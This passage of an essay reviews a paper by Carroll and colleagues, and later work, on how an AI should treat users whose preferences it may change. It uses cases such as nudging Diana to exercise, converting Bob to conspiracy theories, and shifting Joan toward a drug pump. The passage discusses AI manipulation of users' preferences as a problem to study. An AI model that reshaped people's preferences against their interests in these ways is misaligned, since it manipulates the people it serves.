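Five of the eight rules leave Joan alone, but Carroll and colleagues aren't satisfied with any of the five. Their reason is clearest in the case of Diana. She is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she hates the idea, but once she has some energy she is glad of the nudge and wants the AI to do it again next time. Her ratings are exactly the same as Bob's, so the five rules that protect Joan would leave Diana on the couch.

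Many people would let the AI nudge Diana but not convert Bob. A rule that uses only the ratings, and how actions change them, can't treat the two cases differently. It would also have to include a judgement that exercise is good for people and conspiracy theories aren't, or at least that one kind of influence is acceptable and the other isn't. I think this is the most important result in the paper, because it means better measurements of what people want wouldn't solve the problem.

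They conclude that every rule they considered either risks influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use, and that there may be no straightforward solution. They don't prove that no rule could work, and their tiny examples show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. They would accept treating one rating as correct if it led to good behaviour, but doubt that anyone could find one that works in every situation. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count.

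Later work has mostly explored the same trade-off. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences and may sometimes ignore illegitimate ones, so designers need to find out what caused a change. That is sensible, but designers would still have to decide which causes are legitimate. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates people whose AI assistants hold them to fixed values while the world around them changes. Strong, static alignment stopped the simulated people from adapting in time. The model is simplified, but it illustrates the harm of always favouring a person's earlier judgement.

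*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. Suppose Joan's undrugged and drugged preferences are 100 units apart, and the AI may shift them by at most 1 unit a month. With only that speed limit, in a little over eight years she could be on the pump and glad to be. A total limit of 20 units would stop the AI well short of that, unless someone reset the baseline each time the AI reached the limit. But the same limit would stop the AI from helping a man leave a cult if his preferences had to shift by 60 units first.
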